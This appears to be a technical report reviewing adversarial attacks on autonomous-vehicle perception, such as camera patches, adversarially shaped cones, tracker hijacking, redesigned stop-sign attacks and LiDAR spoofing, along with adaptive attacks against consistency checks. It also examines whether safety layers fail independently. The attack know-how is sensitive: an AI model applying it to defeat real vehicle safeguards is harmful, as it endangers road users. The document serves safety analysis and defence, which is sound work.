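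The researchers placed a one-metre square patch on the back of a vehicle ahead and measured the detectors' average confidence in that vehicle. It fell from 0.73 to 0.16 across the six detectors. Every detector's average ended below the team's cut-off of 0.3, and the highest was 0.22. The LiDAR data still contained the whole vehicle, with its shape and position unchanged. The paper reports that the LiDAR-only versions of fusion detectors do much better than the camera-only versions, so a separate LiDAR detector would probably have found the vehicle. This is the plainest failure of premise 4, because one sensor had good data and the car still failed to detect the obstacle.

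A patch on the road in front of the car was less successful. The team optimised one against each of the six detectors, and two failed badly. Their mean average precision, a standard score for detection accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.55. The other four detectors' scores hardly changed. The two vulnerable detectors, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams, process images with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. The detectors that resisted mostly use convolutional networks, which focus on small areas of the image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of the vulnerable detectors with a convolutional network for images, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

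The four detectors therefore withstood an attack designed for them, but only when the attacker was limited to the road surface. With access to the vehicle itself, the same attacker beat all six detectors. The attacks also depended on distance. On one vulnerable detector, a larger road patch cut accuracy by about 60% or more at 7 to 9 metres but by less than 1% at 10 metres. The team designed this patch for a car waiting at a traffic light. A car approaching at speed would have detected the pedestrians behind the patch long before the patch could affect it. The patch on the vehicle worked from farther away. At 15 metres, a one-square-metre patch still cut the score by 78%, while a patch half as wide cut it by only 4%.

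The physical evidence is again partial, because no LiDAR scanned the scene with the patch in it. Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch, photographed three people standing near it, and substituted the photographs for the camera images in 30 recorded frames. They kept the original LiDAR data, which roughly matched because the people stood where pedestrians had stood in the recording. Average detection confidence for the three people fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

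Ordinary redundancy tests would not reveal this weakness. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that a BEVFusion detector still located most objects accurately when simulated obstructions such as fog degraded the camera image and the LiDAR stayed clean. From this, developers could reasonably conclude that the detector falls back on the LiDAR when the camera fails. But a patch supplies strong misleading features, while fog only weakens the features, as in the example where the camera's contribution fell to −1.5 rather than to zero.

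### A recent attack on fusion detectors

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted traffic cones into nuScenes recordings and attacked two fusion detectors that Cheng and colleagues had also tested, DeepInteraction and one version of BEVFusion. They began with their own adaptation of the 2021 attack, which changed only the cone's shape and used a single shape for all scenes. It hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of cases but from BEVFusion in only 3%, and it barely changed BEVFusion's average score.

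The team's new method, also limited to changes of shape, hid the cone from BEVFusion in 60% of cases. When it changed the cone's colours as well, it succeeded in 81% of cases against BEVFusion and 100% against DeepInteraction. The 3% was therefore due more to a weak search or a tighter budget than to a strong detector. The new method allowed the surface to move by up to 10 cm, five times the limit per coordinate in 2021, so part of the gain may come from a cone that looks more damaged. The team making the comparison also had an interest in the older attack doing badly.

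Cui and colleagues then fed the detectors a mixture of clean and attacked data, to see how much each sensor contributed. These are the average confidence scores for the cone, with 0.3 as the cut-off:

| Camera data | LiDAR data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.18 | 0.02 |

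The two networks have different weak points. Attacked camera data alone brought DeepInteraction's average almost to zero, despite a clean point cloud. BEVFusion depended more on the LiDAR, and its average fell below the cut-off when only the LiDAR data was bad. In each case the clean sensor was not enough to keep the cone detected on average, so premise 4 fails for both detectors. A designer could not have known from the term "camera-LiDAR fusion" which sensor an attacker would need to target.

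Both detectors also combine the current LiDAR scan with nine or ten earlier ones, so test results depend on how those earlier scans are simulated. The attack on BEVFusion succeeded in 82% of cases when the team simulated the cone separately in each earlier scan, using the car's position at the time, but in 59% when they copied the current scan's points into the earlier ones. Copying the points therefore makes the detector look more robust than it is.

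All these tests were digital, and the attacker had full access to each network. The attack on BEVFusion also weakened at close range. In a test with cones optimised for several viewing angles, the average score was 0.17 at 10 metres but 0.35 at 5 metres, above the cut-off. So a car might detect the cone, but too late to stop at ordinary speeds.

### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar, which uses a third physical principle, to make attacks harder. They doubted that it would solve the problem, because changing an object's shape may also alter its radar returns, and radar detectors are neural networks too. According to Cui and colleagues, researchers have since published an attack on the fusion of all three sensors.

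In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine cameras with radar. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. Moderate camera disturbances, such as blur or the distortion from an extra lens, caused severe errors in both tasks. Disturbing the radar did much less harm, especially to object detection.

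Zhou and colleagues explain the radar result partly by the filtering that these systems apply to sparse radar data, and partly by their heavy reliance on the camera. Bad radar data does little harm to a network that gives the radar little weight, but for the same reason the network has little to fall back on when someone attacks the camera. Adding a radar to such a network would therefore not give the developers in the running example another layer of defence.

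Their attackers did not use the networks' gradients or attack both sensors together. The severe camera results are therefore probably not the worst an attacker could achieve, and the mild radar results are weak evidence that radar is safe from a designed attack.

### Defences for fused detectors

Cao and colleagues tried several defences from image classification on their own attack. Smoothing the inputs worked best among the simple transformations, cutting the adversarial cone's success rate to 66% without harming detection of an ordinary cone. Retraining the YOLO camera network on attacked examples cut the bench's success rate from 100% to 69%, while a low-compute form of adversarial training only cut it to 95%. They did not redesign the attack to get around the smoothing, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers have beaten this kind of transformation before. The 66% is therefore best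 read as a static attacker's success rate.

Tu and colleagues had more success with a fuller version of adversarial training, updating the rooftop object as the detector learned. The share of hidden cars on Xenith fell from 43% to 8%, and to under 4% when they also added components that suppress noise in the image features. Average precision on ordinary scenes dropped by less than one percentage point. Compressing the images had no effect. The adversarial training results are the best defence figures among these experiments, but the team does not say whether it built a new attack against the hardened detector. Image-classifier defences with similarly good figures failed once someone designed an attack for them, which is a reason to run that test before relying on the 4% figure. Tu and colleagues also warn that the training may not protect against kinds of attack that it did not include.

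Developers can restore premise 4 by running a separate LiDAR detector beside the fusion network and having the car brake for anything either one reports. The camera-only patch would then probably fail, because it does not change the point cloud. A cone shaped to defeat both detectors could still succeed. An attacker who cannot hide an obstacle may also be able to stop the car by making either detector report one that does not exist. In the Xenith tests, the rooftop object made the fusion detector report nonexistent cars in 12% of cases, sometimes far from the object itself, and adversarial training with noise suppression reduced this only to 8%.

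## Tracking, consistency checks and emergency braking as further layers

Cao and colleagues' altered cone escaped both networks in every frame of the simulated approach. Many other attacks work only in some frames or from some distances, so the tracker, the consistency checks and the emergency brake may still help.

### How many missed frames a tracker can bridge

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how most trackers work. In each frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions by how much their boxes overlap, and updates each object's position and velocity. It accepts a new object only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and deletes an object after R frames in a row without a match. One published recommendation is 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames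 at 30 frames a second.

Suppose a car with these settings approaches the cone at 10 m/s and is already tracking it. An attack that hides the cone for one second fails because the track survives. To remove the track, the attack has to hide the cone for 60 frames in a row, during which the car covers 20 metres. If the car should start braking 28.7 metres from the cone, as in the earlier example, the attack has to start hiding the cone when the car is nearly 49 metres away.

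A high success rate per frame may therefore not be enough. If an attack hides the cone in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, it has a 0.18% chance of hiding the cone in 60 given frames in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack on the detector alone needs to succeed in more than 98% of frames, which no earlier attack had come close to.

But 60 frames is a long time to keep a track without a detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings under which Baidu's Apollo deletes a track after six missed frames and Autoware.AI after five. With the six-frame setting, the same attack, which hides the object in 90% of frames, has a 53% chance of removing the track over any given six frames if misses are independent. But consecutive frames show almost the same view, so misses tend to cluster, which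 helps the attacker further.

The tracker can also help the attacker. If the attack starts before the detector has found the cone, there is no track to preserve, and H delays the creation of one. A detector with an independent 50% chance of finding the cone in each frame has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it in six given consecutive frames.

### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues also showed how to defeat a tracker in very few frames. They put a patch on the back of a car that makes the detector replace the car's real box with a similar one shifted slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track and gives the track a false sideways velocity. By the time the detector finds the real car again, the track has drifted too far to match it. The false track then survives for up to R frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it H times.

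The test used 20 clips of real driving at 30 frames a second. On average, the attack had to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only erased the car's box succeeded at most about 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

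The effect depends on the direction of the shift. A parked car's track can drift into the lane and stay there for two seconds, which could make the approaching car brake hard unnecessarily. Moving the track of a car ahead out of the lane hides that car for only the 0.2 seconds that H requires, or 2 metres of travel at 10 m/s, unless the patch keeps suppressing the real box.

The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the clips by hand, edited the patch into the video and optimised it afresh for each frame, which isn't possible with a printed sticker. They also counted an attack as successful if the tracker lost the car, whether or not a crash would have followed. Still, the experiment shows that a tracker, which is designed to smooth over errors, can prolong the effect of a bad frame beyond the thirtieth of a second it would otherwise last.

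### From fooled detectors to cars that fail to stop

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on detectors make a car break traffic rules. They took five combinations of attack and detector, printed the altered stop signs at full size, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres along the line a car would drive to measure the detection rate at each distance. They then ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's own movements determine what it sees next. The simulator removed the stop sign from the detector's output often enough to match the measured rates, and a tracker, a planner and a controller used that output to drive the car. The simulated car had no separate emergency brake.

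The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective one hid it in 71%. But no car ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs for each combination of speed and attack. The attacks worked mainly at distances that didn't matter for braking. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph the braking distance is about 15 metres, so the car was tracking the sign when it needed to brake.

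The team then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches for all apparent sizes of the sign equally. A car at constant speed sees the sign at a small size for many frames and at a large size for only a few, so Wang and colleagues weighted each size *s* by 1/*s*². They also ignored sizes that correspond to distances at which the car can no longer stop, or at which the detector cannot yet find even an ordinary sign. The remaining distances are the critical range in this table:

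| Detector attacked | Frames fooled in critical range, original | Frames fooled in critical range, redesigned | Runs past the sign, original | Runs past the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33% | 85% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 27% | 57% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure also required an extra term that smoothed the patch. Averaged over the six redesigned cases, the car ran the sign about 70% of the time. Developers who tested their tracker with the original attacks would have recorded a miss rate of zero per approach, and multiplying the layers' miss rates together would have given zero for the whole stack.

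The zero success rate also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking strength for one attack at 35 mph. The attack's original version never worked when the car braked at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. An older attack, which puts a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt, caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs in its original form and 82% after a redesign, so stop signs may have been an easy case for the car.

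The simulation may also understate the original attacks, because the paper's description suggests that it dropped detections separately in each frame. That would have removed the long runs of misses that delete a track. At a 60% miss rate, six misses in a row have a probability of 4.7% if frames are independent, but up to 60% if misses cluster completely, so the independence assumption matters for frames as well as for layers.

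*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested closed-loop attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands rather than passing a list of objects from one layer to the next. The attacks disturbed only the cameras, for example with blur that sound waves can cause in an image stabiliser, and the driving score fell by up to 99%. Intermittent attacks, in some tests only once every four or eleven 0.05-second simulation steps, were enough to cause severe failures, although a tracker should bridge such brief disturbances.

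The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences, so a car that freezes in the road also scores badly. The test shows that clean data from other sensors did not protect these two systems, but it used a single route of 1,130 metres, so it doesn't give a crash rate.

### Checking that an object moves like its label

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement matches its label. A small neural network takes the positions, heights and widths of the object's boxes from the tracker and predicts what kind of object it is. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames. The false alarm rate for ordinary objects was 5% on recordings of real traffic and 8% on simulated traffic.

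The test attacks were meant to make a detector label a car as a person, which could cause hard braking on a motorway. Static attackers optimised a patch against the detector alone. For the adaptive attack, Man and colleagues added a second term to the attacker's loss, which rewarded boxes that PercepGuard would also classify as a person. The attack could, for instance, make the car's box tall and narrow.

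| Attack | Data | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Static, largest patch | Real traffic | 100% |
| Adaptive, smallest patch | Real traffic | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, largest patch | Real traffic | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, anything except the sky | Real traffic | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, largest patch, check also uses speed data | Simulated | 99.4% |
| The same, attacker also falsifies the car's speed reading | Simulated | 85.3% |
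| The same, attacker falsifies the speed reading and LiDAR | Simulated | 72.7% |

The largest patch measured 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, enough to cover the back of most cars in the recordings. In the fourth row, the attacker could change more than half the image, as someone with a very bright projector might. The paper states that 62.7% of those attacks both fooled the detector and escaped the check, but its own formula gives about 51%. Both figures are far above the 12.6% for the largest patch.

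Speed data helps because a person can't keep pace with a car at 40 mph. But when the attacker controlled all three sources, the check detected fewer attacks than the version without speed data. Man and colleagues suggest a network with more inputs is easier to attack. They also argue that synchronising three attacks would be extremely difficult, and that falsifying the speed reading requires equipment within a few centimetres of the car.

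In road tests with a monitor or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. The two misses occurred at about 2 mph, a plausible speed for a person. An attacker could choose to act at such low speeds, for instance in a traffic jam, though a driver would then have time to react.

PercepGuard can only check objects that have been detected. If an attack hides the cone completely, there is no box or label to check and PercepGuard raises no alarm, so adding it to the running example would not lower the joint miss rate for hidden cones. Its 99% detection rate is for a different attack, so multiplying it into the product would violate premise 2. *VOGUES*, which checks whether the components of a tracked object behave consistently over time, reports 96.8% detection with 3.3% false alarms. It also reports that adaptive attackers needed perturbations 30 times stronger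 than those in earlier tracking attacks.

### Checking for fake objects in LiDAR data

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) is designed to detect phantom objects created by laser spoofing. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow behind it, a region with almost no points. A phantom made of at most 200 injected points cannot create such a shadow at close range. Shadow-Catcher calculates where each detected object's shadow should be and scores the points there, giving more weight to those near the object and the shadow's centre line.

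In tests on 600 recorded scenes with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists inserted 5 to 8 metres ahead, Shadow-Catcher caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. The attacks were static.

The team's adaptive attacker had a more dangerous goal, to make the system dismiss a real object as a phantom by injecting points into its shadow. Assuming that this attacker knew the classifier and could place every point perfectly, the researchers calculated that the attack needs at least 200 points. They also assumed, based on the strongest earlier demonstration, that an attacker can inject at most 200 points, so the check holds with no margin. The calculation starts from an empty shadow, which 86% of the real objects had, so an attacker might need fewer points against the others. Adding the check also gave attackers a new way to hide an object.

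Beyond about 10 metres, the LiDAR returns so few points from the ground that an attacker could imitate a genuine shadow. Hau and colleagues consider a 10-metre range sufficient because attackers want a phantom close to the car. But a phantom 20 metres away would still be within the 28.7-metre safety distance and could also make the car brake.

Results for such checks may not carry over to other data. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that CARLO, an earlier detector that checks whether laser pulses pass through the space a detected object should fill, cut one attack's success rate from over 95% to below 5%. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack that shrank the phantom's box, but the attack did not defeat CARLO. In *ADoPT* (2023), Cho, Cao and colleagues ran CARLO on nuScenes recordings, where the LiDAR has only 32 beams. It detected 48% of dense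 fake cars but also raised false alarms on 47% of ordinary frames, so it was hardly better than chance.

3D-TC2, which compares detections with objects' predicted positions, did better in the same retest. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reported 98% detection of fake vehicles, and Cho and colleagues also measured about 98%. But they found false alarms on about 20% of frames, and detection of fake pedestrians was only 48% or 57%, depending on the LiDAR network. Their own method compares raw points over time without using detected boxes, and they report over 85% detection with under 10% false alarms.

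Shadows can also reveal a missed obstacle. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches the point cloud for empty regions and works back to whatever blocked the laser. A cone shaped to fool a neural network still blocks the laser, so this kind of check could help in the running example. The attacker would have to fill in the shadow as well as fool the networks.

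### When the emergency brake is a separate layer

An emergency brake adds protection to the extent that it still works when the other layers have failed. A brake that uses only the fused object list misses whatever the list lacks, so in the running example the joint miss rate would stay at 1% instead of falling to 0.1%, even if the two detectors were independent. Similarly, if an attacker hijacks a track so that the list places the car ahead in the next lane, the brake finds nothing in the vehicle's path.

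An emergency brake that reads the LiDAR points directly does not depend on the networks, but it uses the same sensor, so an attack that blinds the LiDAR affects both the brake and the networks. A brake that uses radar instead would avoid this problem, unless the perception system also relies on that radar.

A shared model can be harder to notice than a shared sensor. In openpilot, a driver-assistance system, one neural network uses camera images to find lane lines, detect the vehicle ahead and plan the car's movements. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put optimised patches on images of the vehicle ahead and measured the error in the network's distance estimate. For vehicles within 20 metres, the strongest attack produced an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise.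 Because the vehicles were so close, an error that large must mean that the network placed them too far away. The researchers used recorded video and did not test braking. But if a car's cruise control and emergency brake both used that estimate, one patch could defeat both, even if separate teams had written the braking software.

Autoware's safety-distance formula and the version of PercepGuard that uses speed data also share an input, the car's own speed. If a falsified sensor reports 5 m/s when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, Autoware's formula gives a safety distance of 5 + 4.2 + 2, or about 11 metres, although the car needs over 26 metres to react and stop at the assumed deceleration. The same false reading would weaken PercepGuard. Developers might count them as separate layers because PercepGuard checks labels and Autoware's formula deals with distances.

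In the simplest case, one power supply feeds both the perception computer and the brake's computer, so a single fault switches off both. This is the kind of common cause that the beta factor describes, and better detectors do not make it less likely. Separate supplies remove this cause, but the two systems may still share a data network, a clock or the wheel brakes.

### What extra alarms cost

Every layer that can stop the car can also stop it for no reason. Suppose three layers each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. If their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one fires is

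1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297

or about 3%. If all three fire on the same inputs, it stays at 1%. Real figures are higher. Taking the reported false-alarm rates of 5% for PercepGuard, 6.9% for Shadow-Catcher and 3.3% for *VOGUES*, and assuming independence and a common unit of counting, at least one would fire for 14.5% of ordinary objects.

Most alarms from these checks would be false even if the checks caught nearly every attack. If an attacker has tampered with one object in a million, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50,000 false alarms for each tampered object. A car that braked at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, and a driver warned every time would soon ignore the warnings.

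Developers therefore make each layer less sensitive. To keep the total at 1% with three independent layers, each may raise a false alarm on only 0.33% of inputs. How much detection this costs depends on the layer. As an illustration, assume that each layer computes a score and raises an alarm above a threshold, and that the scores of ordinary and attacked inputs follow bell curves of equal width. A layer that misses 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate then misses 18.5% at 0.33%. If the misses are independent, the stack misses

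0.185³ = 0.0063

or 0.63% of attacks, about six times the 0.1% that the developers get by multiplying the original rates.

That is still much better than a single layer. But an attacker who targets all three layers jointly can make them miss the same attacks, and the stack then misses 18.5%, compared with 10% for one layer at its original threshold. The false alarms come from ordinary traffic, so they may still occur at different times in each layer. In that case the false alarms add up across the layers, but the extra layers catch no additional attacks.

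If each of the three layers independently raises false alarms 1% of the time, requiring two of them to agree would instead reduce the overall false alarm rate to about 0.03% without changing any threshold. As already described, however, an attacker would then have to defeat only two layers.

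## How developers and safety standards rely on independence

Extra layers cause more false alarms and may add little protection against a joint attack. Developers still have a strong practical reason to treat the layers as independent, because without that assumption they can hardly collect enough test data to show that a car is safe.

### What multiplication saves in testing

Suppose developers run N trials and see no misses. A stack with a true miss rate of p would produce that result with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If this is below 5%, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. For small p, Gottschalk and colleagues simplify the condition to

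N ≥ −ln(α) / p

where α is the accepted risk of a false claim, here 0.05. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the developers need about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a joint miss rate of 0.1%.

If the three layers are independent, each one only has to miss less than 10% of the time. Each of the three tests could pass a bad layer by luck, so Gottschalk and colleagues divide α by three. Since −ln(0.05/3) is about 4.1, each layer needs 4.1/0.1 = 41 trials without a miss, for a total of 123 trials instead of 3,000.

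A layer that misses 10% of attacks would pass such a test, with no misses in 41 trials, only 1.3% of the time. It would need a miss rate of about 1.7% to have an even chance of passing. The developers in the running example saw each layer miss one attack in ten, which doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true rate is 10% or lower. If they saw ten misses in 100 trials, for example, the true rate could be as high as 16%.

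The saving is far larger at the failure rates that matter for road deaths. Germany had one death per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may cause at most half of the remaining deaths. Even if one camera frame for every ten metres driven is enough, direct proof takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of the country's annual output. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number of frames to 52 million. For three, the paper gives 1.5 million, but it omits the correction for multiple tests, which raises the number to about 2.1 million.

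Almost all of the reduction in required frames depends on the two subsystems missing independently. If their misses have a correlation φ of only 0.01, the requirement rises from 52 million frames to 37 billion.

Proving that the correlation φ is small enough takes about as much data as testing the joint miss rate directly. For multiplication to work, φ has to be about as small as p, the miss rate of each layer. An estimate of φ from N trials has a typical error of about 1/√N, which must be smaller than p, so N must be larger than 1/p². A direct test also needs about 1/p² trials, because the joint miss rate that developers set out to prove is p² for two independent layers. In each trial, both layers also have to process the same input.

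### Mobileye's case for three subsystems

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued explicitly for multiplying failure probabilities. They worked at Mobileye, which makes camera-based driving systems. They estimated that human driving carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and wanted automated cars to reach one in a billion. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

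Their solution is to build three subsystems separately, each with a different technology. Each one judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car goes by the majority. A subsystem can err by missing a danger or by reporting a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that the errors are fully independent. They call two errors *one side c-approximate independent* if

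P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first occurs) × P(second occurs)

The two errors may coincide at most c times as often as they would by chance. With c = 1, they may coincide no more often than independent errors would. The condition sets only an upper limit because errors that coincide less often than chance do no harm.

A majority of three can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs of subsystems, and if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair misses together with probability at most cp². The majority therefore misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total is

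P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 10⁵ examples are enough to validate each subsystem, instead of 10⁹ for the whole system. That is the right order of magnitude, but by the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence would take about 370,000 hours without an error, because developers have to support six error rates at once.

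The bound is mathematically sound, and its value depends on c. For two layers with the same miss rate,

c = 1 + φ(1 − p)/p

so, as with the joint miss rate, a given φ does more damage when the layers are good. At a φ of 0.01 and a miss rate of one in 100,000, c is about 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the target. For the same reason, developers can't measure c on weak detectors, such as the nuScenes pair with its ratio of about 1.5, and reuse it for strong ones.

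Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption with physical reasoning but report no measurement of c. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but work poorly in bad weather. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects in such weather and the LiDAR to report ghosts, reflections from particles in the air. Because their definition treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not count as coinciding. They add that a car whose LiDAR reports dangers in fog will drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

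This account is plausible for weather, but it leaves out other reasons why two detectors miss the same object, such as distance, small size or an unusual shape. The measured correlations between camera and LiDAR detectors suggest that these factors matter.

The probabilities refer to ordinary driving. The paper defines a sensing system's accuracy over a distribution of situations built from recordings of many human drivers. An automated car would drive somewhat differently, but the team accepts this because they expect the difference to be minor and want to repeat the validation offline after every major software update. Their discussion of sensing errors covers weather, metal objects and reflections but does not mention attackers.

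Against an attacker, p would be a bigger problem than c. Suppose a printed cone defeats all three subsystems every time. Then P(both occur) and the product of the separate probabilities are both 1, so the condition holds with c = 1. But p is now 1 instead of one in 100,000, and the bound of 6cp² is useless. Even if Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right about independence, the recorded driving would provide no evidence about how the subsystems respond to this cone.

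### One car that drives on cameras and another on radar and LiDAR

Mobileye later reduced its subsystems to two. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, presents the design on behalf of Intel, then Mobileye's owner. One subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses radar and LiDAR, and each must be able to drive the car alone. Weast contrasts this with the usual practice of combining all sensors in one channel, which can fail if mud covers the camera.

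The target is a mean time between failures of 10 million hours. Weast asks each subsystem for 10,000 hours, multiplies the two figures and gets 100 million. A fleet of 100 vehicles could prove the 10,000 hours within a few months. (Some of the paper's other sums are wrong. It converts 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour into 30 billion miles, when the answer is 300 million.)

Multiplying mean times in this way assumes that each subsystem's failures are spread evenly over the hours of driving. Suppose instead that they occur only in difficult encounters, which happen once every 1,000 hours, and that each subsystem misses one in ten of these. Each fails once every 10,000 hours, as required. Even if the two are independent within these encounters, both fail in one encounter in 100, which is once every 100,000 hours. That is only twice the 50,000 hours that Weast gives for a human driver's injury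 accidents, and a thousandth of the figure that multiplication gives.

Mobileye has repeated the claim on its website. It says that splitting the subsystems by sensor makes them more independent, so the chance of both missing a critical object is the product of their separate chances. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says this cuts the validation data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands, while its *AV safety demands true redundancy* gives the starting figure as only "millions". The company also reports that it has built two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and LiDAR alone.

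Two cars that can each drive by themselves are good evidence for premise 4, that one working layer is enough. The design also avoids a weakness of network fusion, where a patch seen only by the camera could hide a vehicle that the LiDAR had scanned clearly. But because the two cars encounter different traffic, they cannot show how often both subsystems would miss the same object. Measuring that requires both subsystems to process the same encounters.

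In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide deck for investors, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if three systems each fail with probability ε, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails with probability on the order of ε². They extend this to decisions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A primary system predicts the lane, a guardian checks the prediction, and a fallback system's prediction is used if the guardian rejects it. The result is wrong exactly when at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently 10% of the time, the result is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same as for a majority vote.

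To shift the perceived lane without triggering the fallback, an attacker therefore needs markings that mislead the primary system and that the guardian accepts. The difficulty depends on how much the guardian has in common with the primary system, which the slides do not specify.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, no longer treat a long mean time between failures as sufficient. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. This requirement can cover hazards that are rare in recorded traffic, as most attacks are.

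Gottschalk and colleagues criticise such schemes in general. In their experiments, even networks that saw different views of an object made correlated errors. They accept that safety arguments may rest on assumptions, as long as someone checks those assumptions carefully.

### BMW's first analysis and what follows it

BMW used similar arithmetic when it developed its Personal Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by BMW engineers and co-authors, works through an example with simplified numbers. A car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and it brakes if two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

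A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still miss one later. To allow for this, the calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each sensor's count, so sensors with zero, one and two misses in 1,000 encounters have estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors are independent, the probability that at least two of them miss a pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

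The example assumes independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors use different physical principles. If the two weaker sensors had a φ of only 0.1, the failure probability would be about 25 in 100,000, more than twenty times higher than under independence. The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because both sensors would miss the pedestrian in an average of only 0.25 of them.

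BMW's method includes steps beyond the first analysis. According to the framework, a simple risk model can be inaccurate if several of its probabilities depend on a common variable. The remedies are to use cautious estimates, split the analysis into narrower scenarios, or build a more detailed model. In a later step, the team estimates how weather and the movement of other traffic affect the sensors, then simulates the whole system many times. The team can also restrict where the system operates. In the worked example, the car hands control back to the driver in rain, which removes one common cause.

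These measures address dependence that engineers can find in field data, experiments and expert knowledge. BMW simulates the joint distribution of weather, traffic and sensor errors on ordinary roads, so the simulation would not cover an attacker who designs an object to fool both sensors unless engineers added that scenario.

### Three claims that share one word

When engineers call two layers independent, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

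| What "independent" refers to | Evidence that would support it | How it could fail in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Failure rates of the parts, separate power and wiring | One power cut disables both detectors |
| Design errors | Both layers' errors on the same ordinary inputs | Both detectors overlook cones that have fallen over |
| Attacks | Joint attacks by skilled testers that fail | One altered shape hides the cone from both detectors |

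When reliability engineers call parts independent, they usually mean that a random fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) models computers that receive data from "three independent sensors (camera, radar, lidar)". This is reasonable for broken parts, since a cracked camera lens doesn't affect a radar. But the phrase would be wrong if readers took it to mean that the three sensors' detectors miss different pedestrians.

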